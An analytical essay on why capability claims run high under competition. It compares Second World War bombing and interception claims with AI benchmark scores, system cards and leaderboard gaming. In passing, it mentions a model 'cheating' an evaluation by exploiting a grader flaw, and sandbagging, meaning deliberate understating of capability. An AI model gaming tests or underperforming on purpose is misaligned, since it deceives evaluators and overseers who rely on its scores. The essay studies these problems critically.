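# How reliable capability claims are when developers compete: the wartime record and AI

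## What counts as a capability claim, and who makes it

After the 1991 Gulf War, the US Army claimed that its Patriot missile had an 80 percent success rate over Saudi Arabia, and later lowered the figure to about 70 percent. Congressional auditors then found strong evidence of a destroyed warhead in only about 9 percent of all Patriot engagements. In 2025, OpenAI reported that its model GPT-5 scored 85.7 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions. Epoch AI, an outside research organisation, measured 84.5 percent when it ran the questions itself.

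A capability claim is a statement, usually a number, about what a weapon or an AI model can do. The people who act on such claims can rarely repeat the measurement. A general planning a raid takes someone's word for how accurately the bombers hit, and a hospital buying software takes someone's word for how often it is right. There is a long record of weapons claims that people later checked against wreckage, enemy files or new tests. Checking of AI claims has barely begun, and the people doing it have to keep up with products that change every few weeks.

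An interested party is anyone who gains or loses from the reported figure, such as a maker, a military service, a crew or an AI developer. A self-reported result is one that a party measures and publishes about its own product. An independent evaluation is a measurement by someone who does not gain from the result and is not controlled by the developer. These labels describe where a number came from, not whether it is right. For example, OpenAI was an interested party when it reported its own GPT-5 score, but the score matched the outside measurement within the margin of error.

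Every success rate also has a denominator, the set of attempts it is calculated over. Suppose an enemy fires 100 missiles, the defenders engage 60 of them with four interceptors each, and 30 of the missiles break up. The defenders have succeeded in 50 percent of engagements, against 30 percent of the missiles fired, and with 12.5 percent of their interceptors. All three figures are correct, so the public learns very little from a spokesman who gives only the percentage. AI scores also depend on the denominator. The GPT-5 example used GPQA Diamond, the hardest 198 of the 448 questions in a larger set called GPQA. Artificial Analysis' *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a running table of outside measurements, now has a top score of 96.3 percent on those 198, and the same model might well get a different percentage on the full set.

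### Who reported on weapons

Wartime figures came from people in very different positions. The crews who fired the weapons were nearest to the event. A confirmed success could bring a pilot or a submarine captain a decoration or a promotion, and it gave the crew some assurance that the danger had been worth it. Crews knew better than anyone where they had aimed and how the weapon behaved as it left them, but they were badly placed to see what happened next. A fighter pilot who watched an enemy aircraft dive away trailing smoke could rarely follow it down to see whether it crashed, and a submarine crew that fired and dived had to judge the result by the sound of an explosion through the hull.

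The services that commanded the crews and bought the weapons had more information than the crews, and more at stake. An air force that could show results had an argument for its budget and strategy, and a government at war wanted good news for the public. A headquarters could correct its crews' figures by comparing reports from many units, photographing the target from the air, and reading captured documents. Often it could do so only after the first figure had gone out, and a correction meant announcing that things were going worse than people thought.

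Builders also made capability claims. They included private firms such as Raytheon, which made the Patriot, and design offices inside the services, such as the US Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for torpedoes. Their contracts and reputations depended on the weapon working. They understood the mechanism in detail and had instruments on their test ranges, so they could measure things no crew could. But they saw almost no combat at first hand, and when a weapon worked on the range and failed at sea, they could suspect the people using it.

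### How an AI developer announces a model

In AI, the same company builds the model, runs most of the tests and sells the product. The public usually sees the results in a launch announcement. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026) is typical in calling Fable 5 "state-of-the-art on nearly all tested benchmarks". A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks for scoring and comparing AI models. Developers generally present the scores in a table, with a row for each benchmark and a column for each model, including rivals' models.

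A developer backs up the announcement with a system card, which reports the model's tests, risks and safeguards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages. Its summary table has 14 rows of scores and compares the new model with two earlier Claude models and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. The new model has the best score in nine rows and loses in five, once to OpenAI and four times to Anthropic's own older models, so the company did not simply drop the tests on which it had slipped. Six rows have no figure for GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic generally takes its rivals' numbers from their own publications or from public leaderboards, so scores in the same row can come from different testers using different test setups.

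The equipment matters because a model works through a harness, which consists of the software, tools and settings that present the task, let the model run commands, and control how long it can think. One benchmark in the table, Terminal-Bench 4.0, consists of 66 engineering and scientific tasks that the model carries out by typing commands into a computer. Anthropic ran its own models in its own coding program, Claude Code, at the maximum thinking setting, and averaged the score over 10 or 15 attempts at each task. The 37.3 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol came from a public leaderboard and a different program, OpenAI's Codex. The gap in scores is therefore a difference between two combinations of model and harness. Anthropic's figures for its own models, however, are close to those on the same leaderboard. For Claude Opus 5, it reported 52.3 percent against the leaderboard's 51.8, and for Fable 5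 its figure was lower than the leaderboard's, at 42.0 against 44.5.

Anthropic itself ran most of the tests in the card, but some came from elsewhere. The company Proximal tested several models on its own benchmark of very long programming tasks, using its own harness, and Fable 5.1 came first there too. Anthropic also engages outside evaluators to examine its models before release. These testers are external, but if a developer chooses the tester and sets the terms of access, it keeps some control, so the evaluation does not meet the definition of independent.

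Announcements and system cards serve different readers. In *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders*, Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) reviewed the announcements of 139 model releases by 11 developers in 2025, counting a model's variants separately where the developer made separate performance claims for them. They found 231 different benchmarks, 63.2 percent of which appeared in only one developer's announcements. They conclude that developers use these scores as "flexible narrative devices" more than as standard measurements. Their count left out technical documents, where developers may well report more, so it describes how companies advertise, not everything they disclose.

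### Incentives that run in both directions

Developers want high scores on most benchmarks, but system cards also include dangerous-capability evaluations, where a low score is reassuring because they test whether a model could help cause serious harm. Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower threshold if it could significantly help people with a basic technical education produce a known weapon, and the higher one if it could replace the scarce experts a team would need to develop a new weapon. Anthropic treats the model as having reached the lower threshold and judges that it falls short of the higher one, "with some uncertainty".

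That judgment rests on experts' opinions as well as test scores. On a scale from 0 to 4 for how much the model helped, two chemistry specialists rated it level with a knowledgeable expert, and a third gave it 0. Test scores also depend on elicitation, the effort made to draw out a model's best performance, so a developer can get a low score by not trying very hard. A model that refuses to answer questions about pathogens will get a low score on them even if it could answer. Anthropic dealt with this by running several of the weapons tests on an earlier version of the model without its safeguards.

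A developer can still bring a model to market after finding that it has dangerous capabilities. In April 2026 Anthropic decided against general release of Claude Mythos Preview because its capabilities had grown so much, and gave it only to a limited set of partners for defensive cybersecurity work. Two months later the company put Fable 5 on general sale with safeguards that pass some queries to a weaker model. A finding of danger therefore delays a release, reduces the number of customers or makes the model less useful, and sometimes does all three. It can also help sales. In the launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic warned that the model's cybersecurity abilities could do serious damage, and a few lines later advertised Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, as having the strongest such abilities in the world.

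The incentive to report a low figure is probably strongest where outsiders have the least evidence. Anthropic also assesses whether a model could dramatically speed up the work of top research teams, a risk it calls Autonomy Threat Model 2. It judged that Mythos 5.1 could not, partly because AI has not brought a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's own progress. Only Anthropic can measure that pace directly, although METR, an outside group that tests AI models, reported findings consistent with the company's broader view of the risk. Not everyone accepts such judgments. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of the next system card, has a section headed "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2".

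Competition strengthens both incentives. Anthropic alone had five launches in five months: Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, Claude Sonnet 5 on 30 June (*System Card*, 2026), Claude Opus 5 on 24 July (*System Card*, 2026), Fable 5.1 on 1 September (system card), and Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 on 9 November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). Each launch came with new scores and had safety tests to finish first. Customers can switch developers, and prices are falling. Fable 5 cost $10 per million tokens of input (a token is a word or a piece of one), and Fable 5.2 costs $8.

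Investors are watching the same tables. Primack (2026) noted in *Anthropic files for its IPO* that AI companies need outside money because revenue has not kept pace with spending. In *Artificial intelligence giant Anthropic files papers to sell shares to the public*, Ortutay and Condon (2026) reported that Anthropic had a net loss of $80.7 billion in the first half of 2026, against $13 billion a year earlier, and named OpenAI, Google, SpaceX and newer American and Chinese firms among its competitors. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, after an offering that raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Investors expect OpenAI to follow. A share offering gives a company a reason to look strong, but also more to lose if it is caught in a falsehood, because American law lets shareholders sue over misleading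 statements.

### Three ways a claim can mislead

Sometimes the figure is false. If two gunners each report the same falling aircraft, the total rises by two when only one fell, though neither lied. The counterpart in AI would be a score that nobody can reproduce with the same model and settings. A developer who invented a score on a public benchmark would run a considerable risk of exposure, because anyone can buy access to a released model and run the benchmark on it. No wartime bureau faced such an easy check, but it does not cover private tests or unreleased models.

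A true figure can come from favourable conditions. A bombsight may achieve the accuracy its maker reports when a practised crew tests it over a desert range in clear weather, but a crew under fire above cloud will not match it. With AI models, the conditions are mostly settings. When Epoch AI tried different prompts and sampling settings with gpt-oss, an OpenAI model, the model's average score on GPQA Diamond ranged from 74 to 80 percent, though the sample was too small to rule out chance. A developer who tried them all and published only the 80 would be reporting a real score from the highest-scoring settings.

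Anthropic's card has milder cases, all disclosed. Its Terminal-Bench row gives 56 percent, with 61 in brackets for Mythos 5.1, which only vetted customers can use. On FrontierCode, a programming benchmark, Anthropic quotes Fable 5.1's score at medium effort, 63.6 percent, which is its best. The model does worse at higher effort because it makes small changes nobody asked for. Anthropic found that an instruction to be brief reduced these changes, but left it out to keep to the official test. Catching this kind of problem requires a test under the user's own conditions, because a faithful re-run reproduces the favourable conditions along with the score.

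Lastly, a true figure may not support the conclusion someone draws from it. This often happens when the figure is a proxy, something easy to record that stands in for the outcome of interest. An interceptor that explodes close to an incoming missile makes a visible flash, and a count of flashes can be accurate while some of the warheads still reach the ground and explode. *Validating Claims About AI* (Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) examines the same problem for GPQA by comparing what someone claims with what the test measured. It finds that a high score largely supports the claim that a model can answer graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. The score gives weaker support to the claim that the model can answer specialised scientific questions in general, because the test covers three sciences and only one format. It offers too little evidence for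 the claim that the model has general reasoning ability. Epoch AI's re-run of GPT-5 cannot help settle that last claim, however closely the numbers agree, because the dispute is over what the questions measure.

In a dangerous-capability evaluation, the same fault can make a model look safer or more dangerous than it is. In one of Anthropic's biology tests, a model must design DNA fragments that would get past the screening at companies that make DNA to order. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 met all the criteria for one of ten pathogens, but it increasingly doubts that the scores are a meaningful guide to what would work in a laboratory. In a test of online influence campaigns, a version of the model without safeguards scored within the range that Anthropic associates with its threshold for harmful manipulation. The company classed the result as inconclusive because the test had become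 too easy to tell models apart and the targets were simulated people. Those are good reasons to distrust the score, but they would apply equally to a low score, when a developer has much less reason to look for them.

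## Why claims run high: error, selection and incentives

Reported successes can outnumber real ones even when every witness is honest. Several people may report the same event, and when success is rare, there are many more failures that could be mistaken for successes than successes that could be missed. Someone then decides which results to publish and what total to use when calculating the success rate. The worked examples in this section use invented numbers to keep the arithmetic simple.

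### Honest errors that add up

Suppose ten fighters fall while attacking a formation of bombers. Three gunners fire at each one, and each gunner has a 60 percent chance of claiming it. The expected number of claims is 10 × 3 × 0.6 = 18. The overclaim ratio (successes claimed divided by successes later confirmed) is therefore 1.8, even though every claim refers to an aircraft that really fell.

The ratio is the number of gunners per target times the chance that each one claims. Ten gunners per target would give a ratio of 6, while a lone fighter pilot with the same habits would underclaim, with a ratio of 0.6. An intelligence officer who could match the reports perfectly would count 9.4 of the ten aircraft on average, because there is a 6.4 percent chance that none of the three gunners claims a given one. But matching is hard when gunners in different bombers see the same aircraft from different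 angles and remember different times, as American crews over Germany did. AI has a weaker version of the problem. If a model leads on three programming benchmarks with much the same tasks, its launch table shows one success as three.

Mistaken sightings can inflate claims more. Suppose 10 of 100 torpedo attacks sink a ship. Observers report a sinking in 90 percent of the successful attacks and 30 percent of the failed ones, perhaps because some torpedoes explode early and look like hits. They report 9 real sinkings and 27 false ones, 36 in all, for an overclaim ratio of 3.6. Three-quarters of their claims are wrong, even though they judged 72 of the 100 attacks correctly.

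If a share p of attempts succeeds, and observers credit a share s of the successes and a share f of the failures, the claimed success rate is sp + f(1 − p). Suppose observers credit 90% of successes and 30% of failures. In 100 attempts, a weapon that never worked would still get credit for 30 successes, and one with 50 real successes would get credit for 60. Above 75 real successes, the claims would be too low. The ratio of claimed to real successes is therefore highest for the weapons that work least often. Claims also understate improvement. If real successes doubled from 10 to 20, claims would rise only from 36 to 42.

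Anyone who knows s and f can calculate the true rate by subtracting f from the claimed rate and dividing by s − f. Here that gives (0.36 − 0.30) / 0.60, or the true rate of 10 percent. Someone who guessed that f was 20 percent would get 23 percent, so the correction is only as good as the estimate of how often observers mistake failure for success.

The same arithmetic applies to a very hard AI benchmark with an automatic grader. If a model solves 2 problems in 100 and the grader wrongly accepts 5 percent of the bad answers, the reported score is about 7 percent. Evaluation cheating, where a model scores well by exploiting a flaw in the test, makes this worse because the model's wrong answers are then ones the grader accepts. Wishful thinking has a similar effect on human observers. If they settle more doubtful torpedo attacks in their own side's favour and f rises to 50 percent, claims rise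 from 36 to 54.

### Choosing what to report

Selective reporting means publishing only the favourable results. Suppose a model's score varies from run to run, following a normal distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The best of N independent runs then has an expected score of μ + σm, where m = N∫xφ(x)Φ(x)^(N−1)dx, and φ and Φ are the standard normal density and cumulative distribution. The value of m is 0.56 for two runs, 1.16 for five, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred, so the first few extra runs raise the expected best score the most.

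How much a developer gains by reporting its best run depends on the test. Suppose there are 200 questions and the model has an 80 percent chance of answering each one correctly. The standard deviation of its score is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 200), or 2.8 percentage points, and the best of ten runs averages 84.4 percent. That is the most that chance could add for a model with this average. A model that always got the same 160 questions right would score 80 percent every time, so choosing the best run would add nothing. Most models are probably between these two cases. With a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of ten would average 83.1 percent. With 2,000 questions, the gain is at most 1.4 points. Publishing the average of all the runs, as Anthropic did for Terminal-Bench, removes the bias.

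The ten tries may also be ten different versions of the model, in which case part of the gain is real. If the versions differ in true quality by as much as their scores vary by chance, about half of the top scorer's lead over the average version will remain when they are tested again. A developer can fairly sell the top-scoring version, as long as it retests that version before publishing a score.

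*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) applies this reasoning to Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, a public ranking of models based on people's votes between pairs of anonymous answers. A few favoured developers could test many variants in private and publish only the best. In a simulation, a family of models with a lower average score overtook a better family that had entered only once.

Hays, Li and colleagues (2026) show in *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* that a developer can gain even without private testing, by openly entering several copies of one model. This works because each copy gets its own random sample of votes. If n developers have equally good models, and one enters k copies while the others enter one each, that developer's chance of coming first is k/(k + n − 1). With ten developers, that is 10 percent for one copy and 36 percent for five. The researchers also simulated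 Arena's rankings as of 1 January 2026, treating the published scores as true. One extra copy moved some models up seven places or more. The gains were larger in specialised rankings with fewer than 30 votes for each pair of models, and mostly disappeared for the very best models, which had few places left to climb.

As a remedy, Hays and colleagues propose that each developer rank its own entries in advance. Arena would then cap each model's score at the lowest score of any entry ranked above it, so a lucky copy would help only if the developer had already ranked it first. A developer might still lie about the order to keep one entry's unlucky score from capping that of another entry that competes in a separate ranking.

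Machine learning has many other questionable practices that fall short of fraud. A developer can choose the most flattering prompt, harness or subset of questions after seeing the results. It can also make a rival's model look worse by testing an old version or putting less effort into tuning its settings. Contamination, the presence of test questions or answers in a model's training data, lets a model reproduce answers it should have worked out. This can happen by accident when a company trains on the open web. Tuning a model repeatedly against the same test is a subtler form of contamination. In the write-up, a developer can quote a single run without a margin of error, leave out the tests that went badly, or describe a narrow test as a measure of reasoning. A careful team could do several of these things without noticing.

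*Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, 2024) gives examples of leading developers making comparisons that favoured their own models. OpenAI used a helpful prompting technique on its new model but not on the models it was compared with, and Anthropic compared its model with an outdated version of GPT-4. But Chan thought that outright fraud was rare and that specific claims about benchmark performance were "almost always correct".

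Averages also leave room for choice. Suppose that model A beats model B by 12 points on one task and loses by 1 point on each of nine others. A's average is 0.3 points higher, so its developer can call it state of the art, although it is worse at nine of the ten tasks and would fall behind if the first were removed. Oh (2026), in *Position*, checked comparisons between the top models on ten public leaderboards for such weaknesses. More than half failed at least one of three tests: the lead was tiny relative to the variation between tasks, the leader won no more than 60 percent of the tasks, or removing a fifth of the tasks or fewer reversed the order. On a benchmark of 57 academic subjects, failures were most common among the top ten models, the ones developers are likely to call state of the art.

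### Accurate counts that mislead

A proxy measure can mislead by a wide margin. Suppose aerial photographs show 60 of 100 factory buildings without roofs after a raid. In 20 of them the bombs also ruined the machines, but in the other 40 the workers put up tarpaulins and start again within a week. An air force that reports 60 factories destroyed has an overclaim ratio of 3, even though it counted the roofs correctly.

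The gap between a proxy and what it stands for tends to widen when people try to raise the proxy. Suppose that 70 of 100 programs written by a model pass a benchmark's automatic tests, and that an experienced engineer would accept 35 of them. The developer then trains the model to pass such tests, after which 85 programs pass and the engineer would accept 36. The score has risen by 15 points, but only one more program is usable.

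A reported success rate can be too high even when the successes are counted correctly, because some failures are left out of the total. Suppose an air force drops 100 guided bombs and 30 hit. It excludes 15 that crews dropped through cloud, 15 that they aimed at the wrong building and 10 with a faulty part, none of which hit the target, and reports 30 hits out of 60, or 50 percent. Each exclusion has a reason, and an engineer studying the guidance system may well want the 50 percent figure. A commander planning tomorrow's raid needs the 30 percent figure, because there will be clouds and faults tomorrow too. Exclusions raise the rate only when they remove a larger share of the failures than of the successes. Leaving out 40 bombs at random would keep the rate near 30 percent. In AI tests, the comparable cases are tasks that crashed, ran out of time or were refused by the model. A developer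 that decides how to count them before the test has much less room to improve the score.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (Esposito and Zhang, 2026) puts several of these problems into one equation. A model's score is q + ξ + ε/B, where q is its true quality, ξ is bias, ε is random noise, and B is the validity of the benchmark. Contamination and training aimed at the test are part of ξ, which repeat runs cannot remove. Picking the best of several runs selects for high ε. B falls as models improve, because a question separates two models only if its difficulty is near the limit of their ability and they have not already seen it.

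Selection therefore raises scores more on an old benchmark. If B halves, the standard deviation of the noise doubles from 2 points to 4, and the gain from choosing the best of ten runs rises from 3.1 points to 6.2. But real scores need not behave this way. When every model scores close to 100 percent, scores have little room to vary, and the bigger problem is that the remaining differences mean very little.

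### When silence counts against the developer

These mechanisms can inflate claims even when no one intends to mislead. But interested parties do have a reason to mislead, and economists have asked what might stop them. One answer is that buyers will assume the worst about anything a seller leaves out.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) considers a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but cannot lie about them, because the buyer can check. Sanford Grossman made essentially the same argument. Suppose five developers have run the same test and scored 90, 80, 70, 60 and 50. If none of them publishes, buyers will assume each model scored the average, 70. The developers with 90 and 80 therefore gain by publishing. Buyers then know that the unpublished scores average 60, so the developer with 70 publishes too. The remaining two scores average 55, so the developer with 60 publishes.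 Buyers can then work out that the last developer has the lowest score, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

Milgrom also considers a buyer who can take in only some of the facts. In one equilibrium the salesman reports the most favourable ones, as a developer might in a launch table. A buyer who understands this is not fooled, because he assumes that no missing result is better than the worst one shown. Buyers lose out if they take the table for a fair sample or do not know how many results there were.

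The argument depends on buyers knowing that the seller has something to hide, as Milgrom acknowledges. Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, asked why managers withhold information they could release without harming the business. He argued that outsiders cannot tell a manager with bad news from one with no news. Suppose there are five more developers who have not run the test, and their models would average 70 if they did. The developers with 90, 80 and 70 publish as before. The silent group now consists of the two with 60 and 50 and the five with no result, and its average is 65.7. The developer with 60 would look worse by publishing, so no one else discloses. Buyers therefore overrate the two weak models and, on average, underrate the five untested ones. *Disclosure when the Market is Unsure of Information Endowment of Managers* (1988) likewise concludes that managers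 will disclose only part of what they know.

An AI developer can often withhold a disappointing internal test result without outsiders knowing that it ran the test. Silence is easier to interpret when the test is a well-known benchmark that every serious developer is sure to have tried.

Publishing a score does not help buyers who cannot check it. A developer whose true score is 50 can announce a 90 as easily as a developer whose true score is 90, so sensible buyers ignore both. A wartime public could not check the claims it was given, and neither can anyone reading the scores of an unreleased model.

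People also seem less suspicious than the theory requires. *Is No News Perceived as Bad News?*, a laboratory study by Jin, Luca and Martin, found that senders disclosed favourable information and withheld less favourable information. How much they withheld depended strongly on what they expected receivers to do, and on average their expectations were correct. This suggests receivers did not punish silence enough to make disclosure worthwhile.

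Sometimes the sender does not know which news its audience wants to hear. Bond and Zeng (2018) study this case in *Silence is Safest*, and cite a finding that the highest-rated restaurants did not disclose their hygiene ratings. Dangerous-capability evaluations have a similarly mixed audience.

When developers want a low score, the same mechanisms make claims too low. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) describes "sandbagging", in which a developer deliberately understates what a model can do, for instance to avoid regulation. Stopping tests early can also understate it. For example, if a model's score on a weapons test averages 40 across different prompts, with a standard deviation of 5, a developer that will add safeguards only above 45 will probably see no need for them after trying one prompt. If it tries ten and takes the best, it should expect a score of about 48. The best of ten would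 be an overclaim in an advertisement, but it is the better estimate in a danger test because someone who wants to misuse the model will also try more than once.

### Whether rivals keep each other honest

A rival has an incentive to publish what a developer leaves out. Gentzkow and Kamenica summarise the main result, from Milgrom and Roberts's 1986 work, which is that the full truth comes out if, whatever the truth is, some interested party wants it known. A developer whose model fails at legal work would like to hide this, but a competitor whose model does not fail will run the comparison and advertise it.

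The condition is hard to meet, because no developer wants to publicise a fault that they all share. If every leading model was trained on the answers to a popular benchmark, every company's score rises and none gains much by saying so. Competition should therefore expose differences between rivals better than it exposes a bad test. Milgrom and Roberts, in *Relying on the Information of Interested Parties*, add that competition may be unnecessary when the decision maker is sophisticated and well informed, and is not generally enough when the decision maker is neither.

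Rivals also have little reason to pay for better tests. Esposito and Zhang argue that the maker of a benchmark captures only part of its value to society, and so spends too little on keeping it valid. The cost keeps rising because only a few experts can write questions hard enough for the newest models.

Competition can reward real improvement. In *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards*, Raman, Fang and Chen (2026) model competition among developers who divide their spending across skills such as mathematics and coding. Each developer tries to maximise its win rate against the others minus its costs, and can win more only by having a better product. In data from Arena and OpenRouter, they find that developers improve more in the categories where they lag, and that the top of the field is getting more crowded. But crowding also makes inflation more tempting, because a gain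 of a few points moves a model past more rivals. In the Arena simulations, the models that gained most from copies had many others close to them in score.

*How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) assumes that developers can cheat by training on some of the datasets in a combined ranking. Suppose a model ranks third on all ten datasets and the leader's average rank is 2.5. If the developer trains the model on three of the datasets and it comes first on those, its average improves to 2.4 and it takes the lead without getting better at anything else.

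Who pays the tester may also matter, but models of this are less conclusive. *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem* (2026) simulates a market in which evaluators depend on revenue from the developers they evaluate. The market became slightly more concentrated when the simulated companies followed simple rules, though that result could easily be chance, and slightly less concentrated when language models made the decisions.

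A race adds pressure to publish quickly. Milgrom mentions George Akerlof's "rat race", in which employees work faster than is best for everyone in order to stand out from less talented colleagues. Competition can reduce checking in the same way. Suppose two developers are about to launch in a market worth 100, and each can either spend an extra week checking its figures or rush. If both make the same choice, they get 50 each. If only one rushes, it gets 70 and the other gets 30. Rushing also leads to errors that cost a developer 10 on average. Each developer still does better by rushing, because it gets 60 instead of 50 if its rival checks and 40 instead of 30 if its rival rushes. Both therefore rush and get 40 each, although they would get 50 each if both checked.

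If the loss from an error is 25 instead of 10, both companies do better by checking. Rivals who expose errors increase that loss, so competition could lead to more checking or less, depending on how soon the errors are exposed and how much customers care. The example shows only that a race can shorten checking. To know whether this has happened among AI developers, we would need evidence about how long their checks take.

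### What each mechanism predicts

The mechanisms leave different traces, which makes it possible to tell them apart once someone has checked a claim.

| Mechanism | When the error should be largest | What a check should find |
|---|---|---|
| Double counting | Many people fire at the same target | Several claims for each real wreck |
| False positives | Success is rare and hard to see | Many claims with no wreck at all, and high claims even for a weapon that seldom works |
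| Best of several runs | The test is short and the developer makes many tries | A lower score when someone runs the same model again |
| Contamination | The test is old and public | The same score on the old questions, and a lower one on new questions of equal difficulty |
| Proxy measure | People train or aim for the proxy | The same figure for the proxy, and a lower one for the outcome |
| Convenient denominator | The reporter chooses exclusions after seeing the results | The same number of successes out of more attempts |
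| Weak elicitation | A low score suits the tester | A higher score when someone else tries harder |

Motives should show up as a pattern across many claims. If honest error explains most of the excess, witnesses with nothing to gain should overclaim about as much as interested parties who had the same view of events. If motives matter, the errors should favour the reporter, overstating capability in advertisements and understating it in danger tests, and they should be smaller where the reporter expects someone to check. If competition keeps developers honest, false comparisons between rivals should not last long, but faults that the whole industry shares could last for years. If racing shortens the checks, developers should have to correct more of their figures after launch when launches are closer together.

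## Combat claims of the Second World War checked against photographs, wreckage and enemy records

During the war, investigators could check a claim against aerial photographs or, once the front had moved on, against wreckage on the ground. The enemy's own loss records were usually better evidence, but the Allies obtained most of them only after victory, so many claims went uncorrected for years.

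### Photographs of night bombing

RAF Bomber Command lost as many as half its aircraft on some early daylight raids, according to War on the Rocks' *(W)Archives*, and it turned to bombing at night. For more than a year afterwards, crews' own reports were almost the only evidence of where their bombs had gone. The command had reason to doubt these reports. Wakelam (2011) notes in *Bomber Harris and Precision Bombing* that in April 1940 it concluded it could not rely on an average crew to find a target at night except in the best visibility. That October its commander, Sir Richard Peirse, estimated that one in three aircraft on shorter flights attacked the main target, and one in five on longer flights.

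In April 1941, planners at the Air Ministry used much more optimistic figures in a plan to attack railway yards around the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial district. They assumed that 80 of every 120 bombers sent out would attack, with an average aiming error of 600 yards, and that about 100 of their 600 high-explosive bombs would hit the yard. *The Making of Bombing Strategy*, part of the official history by Webster and Frankland (1961), records that the planners thought these assumptions conservative, because crews were claiming that 80 percent of aircraft had attacked the main target. On 9 July 1941 the Air Ministry ordered Bomber Command to carry out the plan.

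Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, doubted the claims and asked David Bensusan-Butt, a young economist on his staff, to check them. Butt examined photographs from 100 raids between 2 June and 25 July 1941. His report gives the number of photographs as 650, while the official history gives 633. The photographs were hard to take because a crewman had to release a flash through the flare chute while the pilot flew level over the target, which pilots disliked, according to *Bomber Command in Crisis, 1941–42 Part I* (2015). Bomber Command had only 75 night cameras in March 1941 and 200 by September.

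Butt identified the ground in each photograph and counted an aircraft as successful if it had come within five miles of its target. This test was generous, because a circle with a five-mile radius covers nearly 80 square miles, and a crew could bomb open fields and still pass. Butt reported on 18 August that only a third of the aircraft recorded as attacking their targets had come that close.

| Aircraft recorded as attacking | Share within five miles |
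|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany as a whole | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

In the railway plan, 80 bombers were supposed to bomb a rail yard with an error of 600 yards. At the Ruhr rate of one in ten, only 8 of them would have come within five miles of the rail yard.

Some accounts give Butt's main result as one in three and others as one in five because they use different denominators. About a third of the bombers sent out did not report an attack, so out of every 90 that took off, about 60 reported an attack and 20 of those came within five miles of the target. That is one in three of the aircraft whose crews reported an attack, and a little over one in five of all those sent out. Planners need the fraction of all aircraft sent out, while the fraction of those reporting an attack shows how far to trust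 a crew's report. War History Online's *Revealing the Ineffectiveness of Early British Night-Bombing Raids* mixes them up, giving one in five as the share of crews reporting success who had come within five miles.

Senior officers disputed the findings. Peirse thought such poor bombing could not have caused the damage already known. Air Vice-Marshal Carr, who commanded one of the bomber groups, argued that a crew might have hit its target without photographing it. Air Vice-Marshal Saundby, on Peirse's staff, blamed bad weather and a sample of only a tenth of the sorties. He also suggested that squadron commanders gave the cameras to the crews they trusted least, though Sir Arthur Harris, who took over the command in 1942, later said the cameras went to the best crews. Sir Charles Portal, the head of the RAF, thought inexperienced navigators had probably taken their pictures too long after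 dropping their bombs.

Butt acknowledged that nearly half the photographs were not taken at the moment of bombing. A bomber covered about three miles a minute, so a late picture could make a near miss look like a failure. But late pictures were just as likely over French ports as over the Ruhr, and crews did more than six times as well at the ports. They also did six times as well under a full moon as under a new one. Poor navigation explains both differences much better than poor photography does. In October, Bomber Command's new operational research section, a group of scientists at its headquarters, reviewed the three months after the report and found that only 15 percent of aircraft had bombed within five miles of their targets.

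Portal suspected that Butt's figures were inaccurate, but agreed that the RAF urgently had to improve its navigation. Until then, senior officers had thought of accuracy mainly as aiming the bombs well, which doesn't help when the aircraft is over the wrong district. The report also made the railway plan look hopeless. In September 1941 the Air Staff proposed instead to destroy 43 German towns with 4,000 heavy bombers, and Portal told Churchill that this could break Germany in six months.

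The new plan took account of the correction by assuming that only 25 percent of the aircraft sent out would attack the target. But it also relied on an untested assumption that six raids like the great raid on Coventry in November 1940 would put a town beyond recovery. The Air Staff had compiled an "index of activity" for bombed British towns, and calculated that Coventry's had fallen by 63 percent after that raid and taken 35 days to recover. Churchill replied that the effects of bombing had proved "greatly exaggerated" and warned against expressing confidence "in terms of arithmetic", though he continued to support a larger bomber force.

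Later evidence supported his doubts and showed that ruined buildings were a poor measure of lost output. The Government of Canada's *The Offensive at Risk*, from the official history of the Canadian air force, reports that air raids had reduced production in Hull and Birmingham by no more than 5 percent. In April 1942 four raids destroyed 70 percent of the old town of Rostock, yet the Heinkel aircraft works there returned to full production within three days.

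Crews' reports of what they had bombed did not become much more accurate, even as navigation improved. By the spring of 1942 many bombers carried Gee, a radio navigation aid that roughly doubled the number reaching the target area. But on the night of 19 May, almost the whole force sent to Mannheim bombed forest fires, and possibly decoys, outside the city. Many crews were certain they had hit the town, and some described features of the streets and river. Harris knew from their photographs that they were wrong.

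*Bomber Command in Crisis* cautions against making too much of the Butt Report, because Bomber Command had already examined photographs in April and June 1941 and found its crews far too optimistic. Butt's contribution was largely to put the evidence in front of the prime minister, within four weeks of the last raid he studied and with figures too striking to keep within the service.

### Counting wrecked tanks

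On 7 August 1944, German armoured forces attacked near Mortain in Normandy, hoping to reach the coast and cut off the American forces that had broken out of the beachhead. Rocket-armed RAF Typhoons flew 294 sorties against them that day, and American fighter-bombers flew about 200. From 7 to 10 August, RAF pilots claimed to have destroyed 84 tanks and American pilots claimed 69, for a total of 153.

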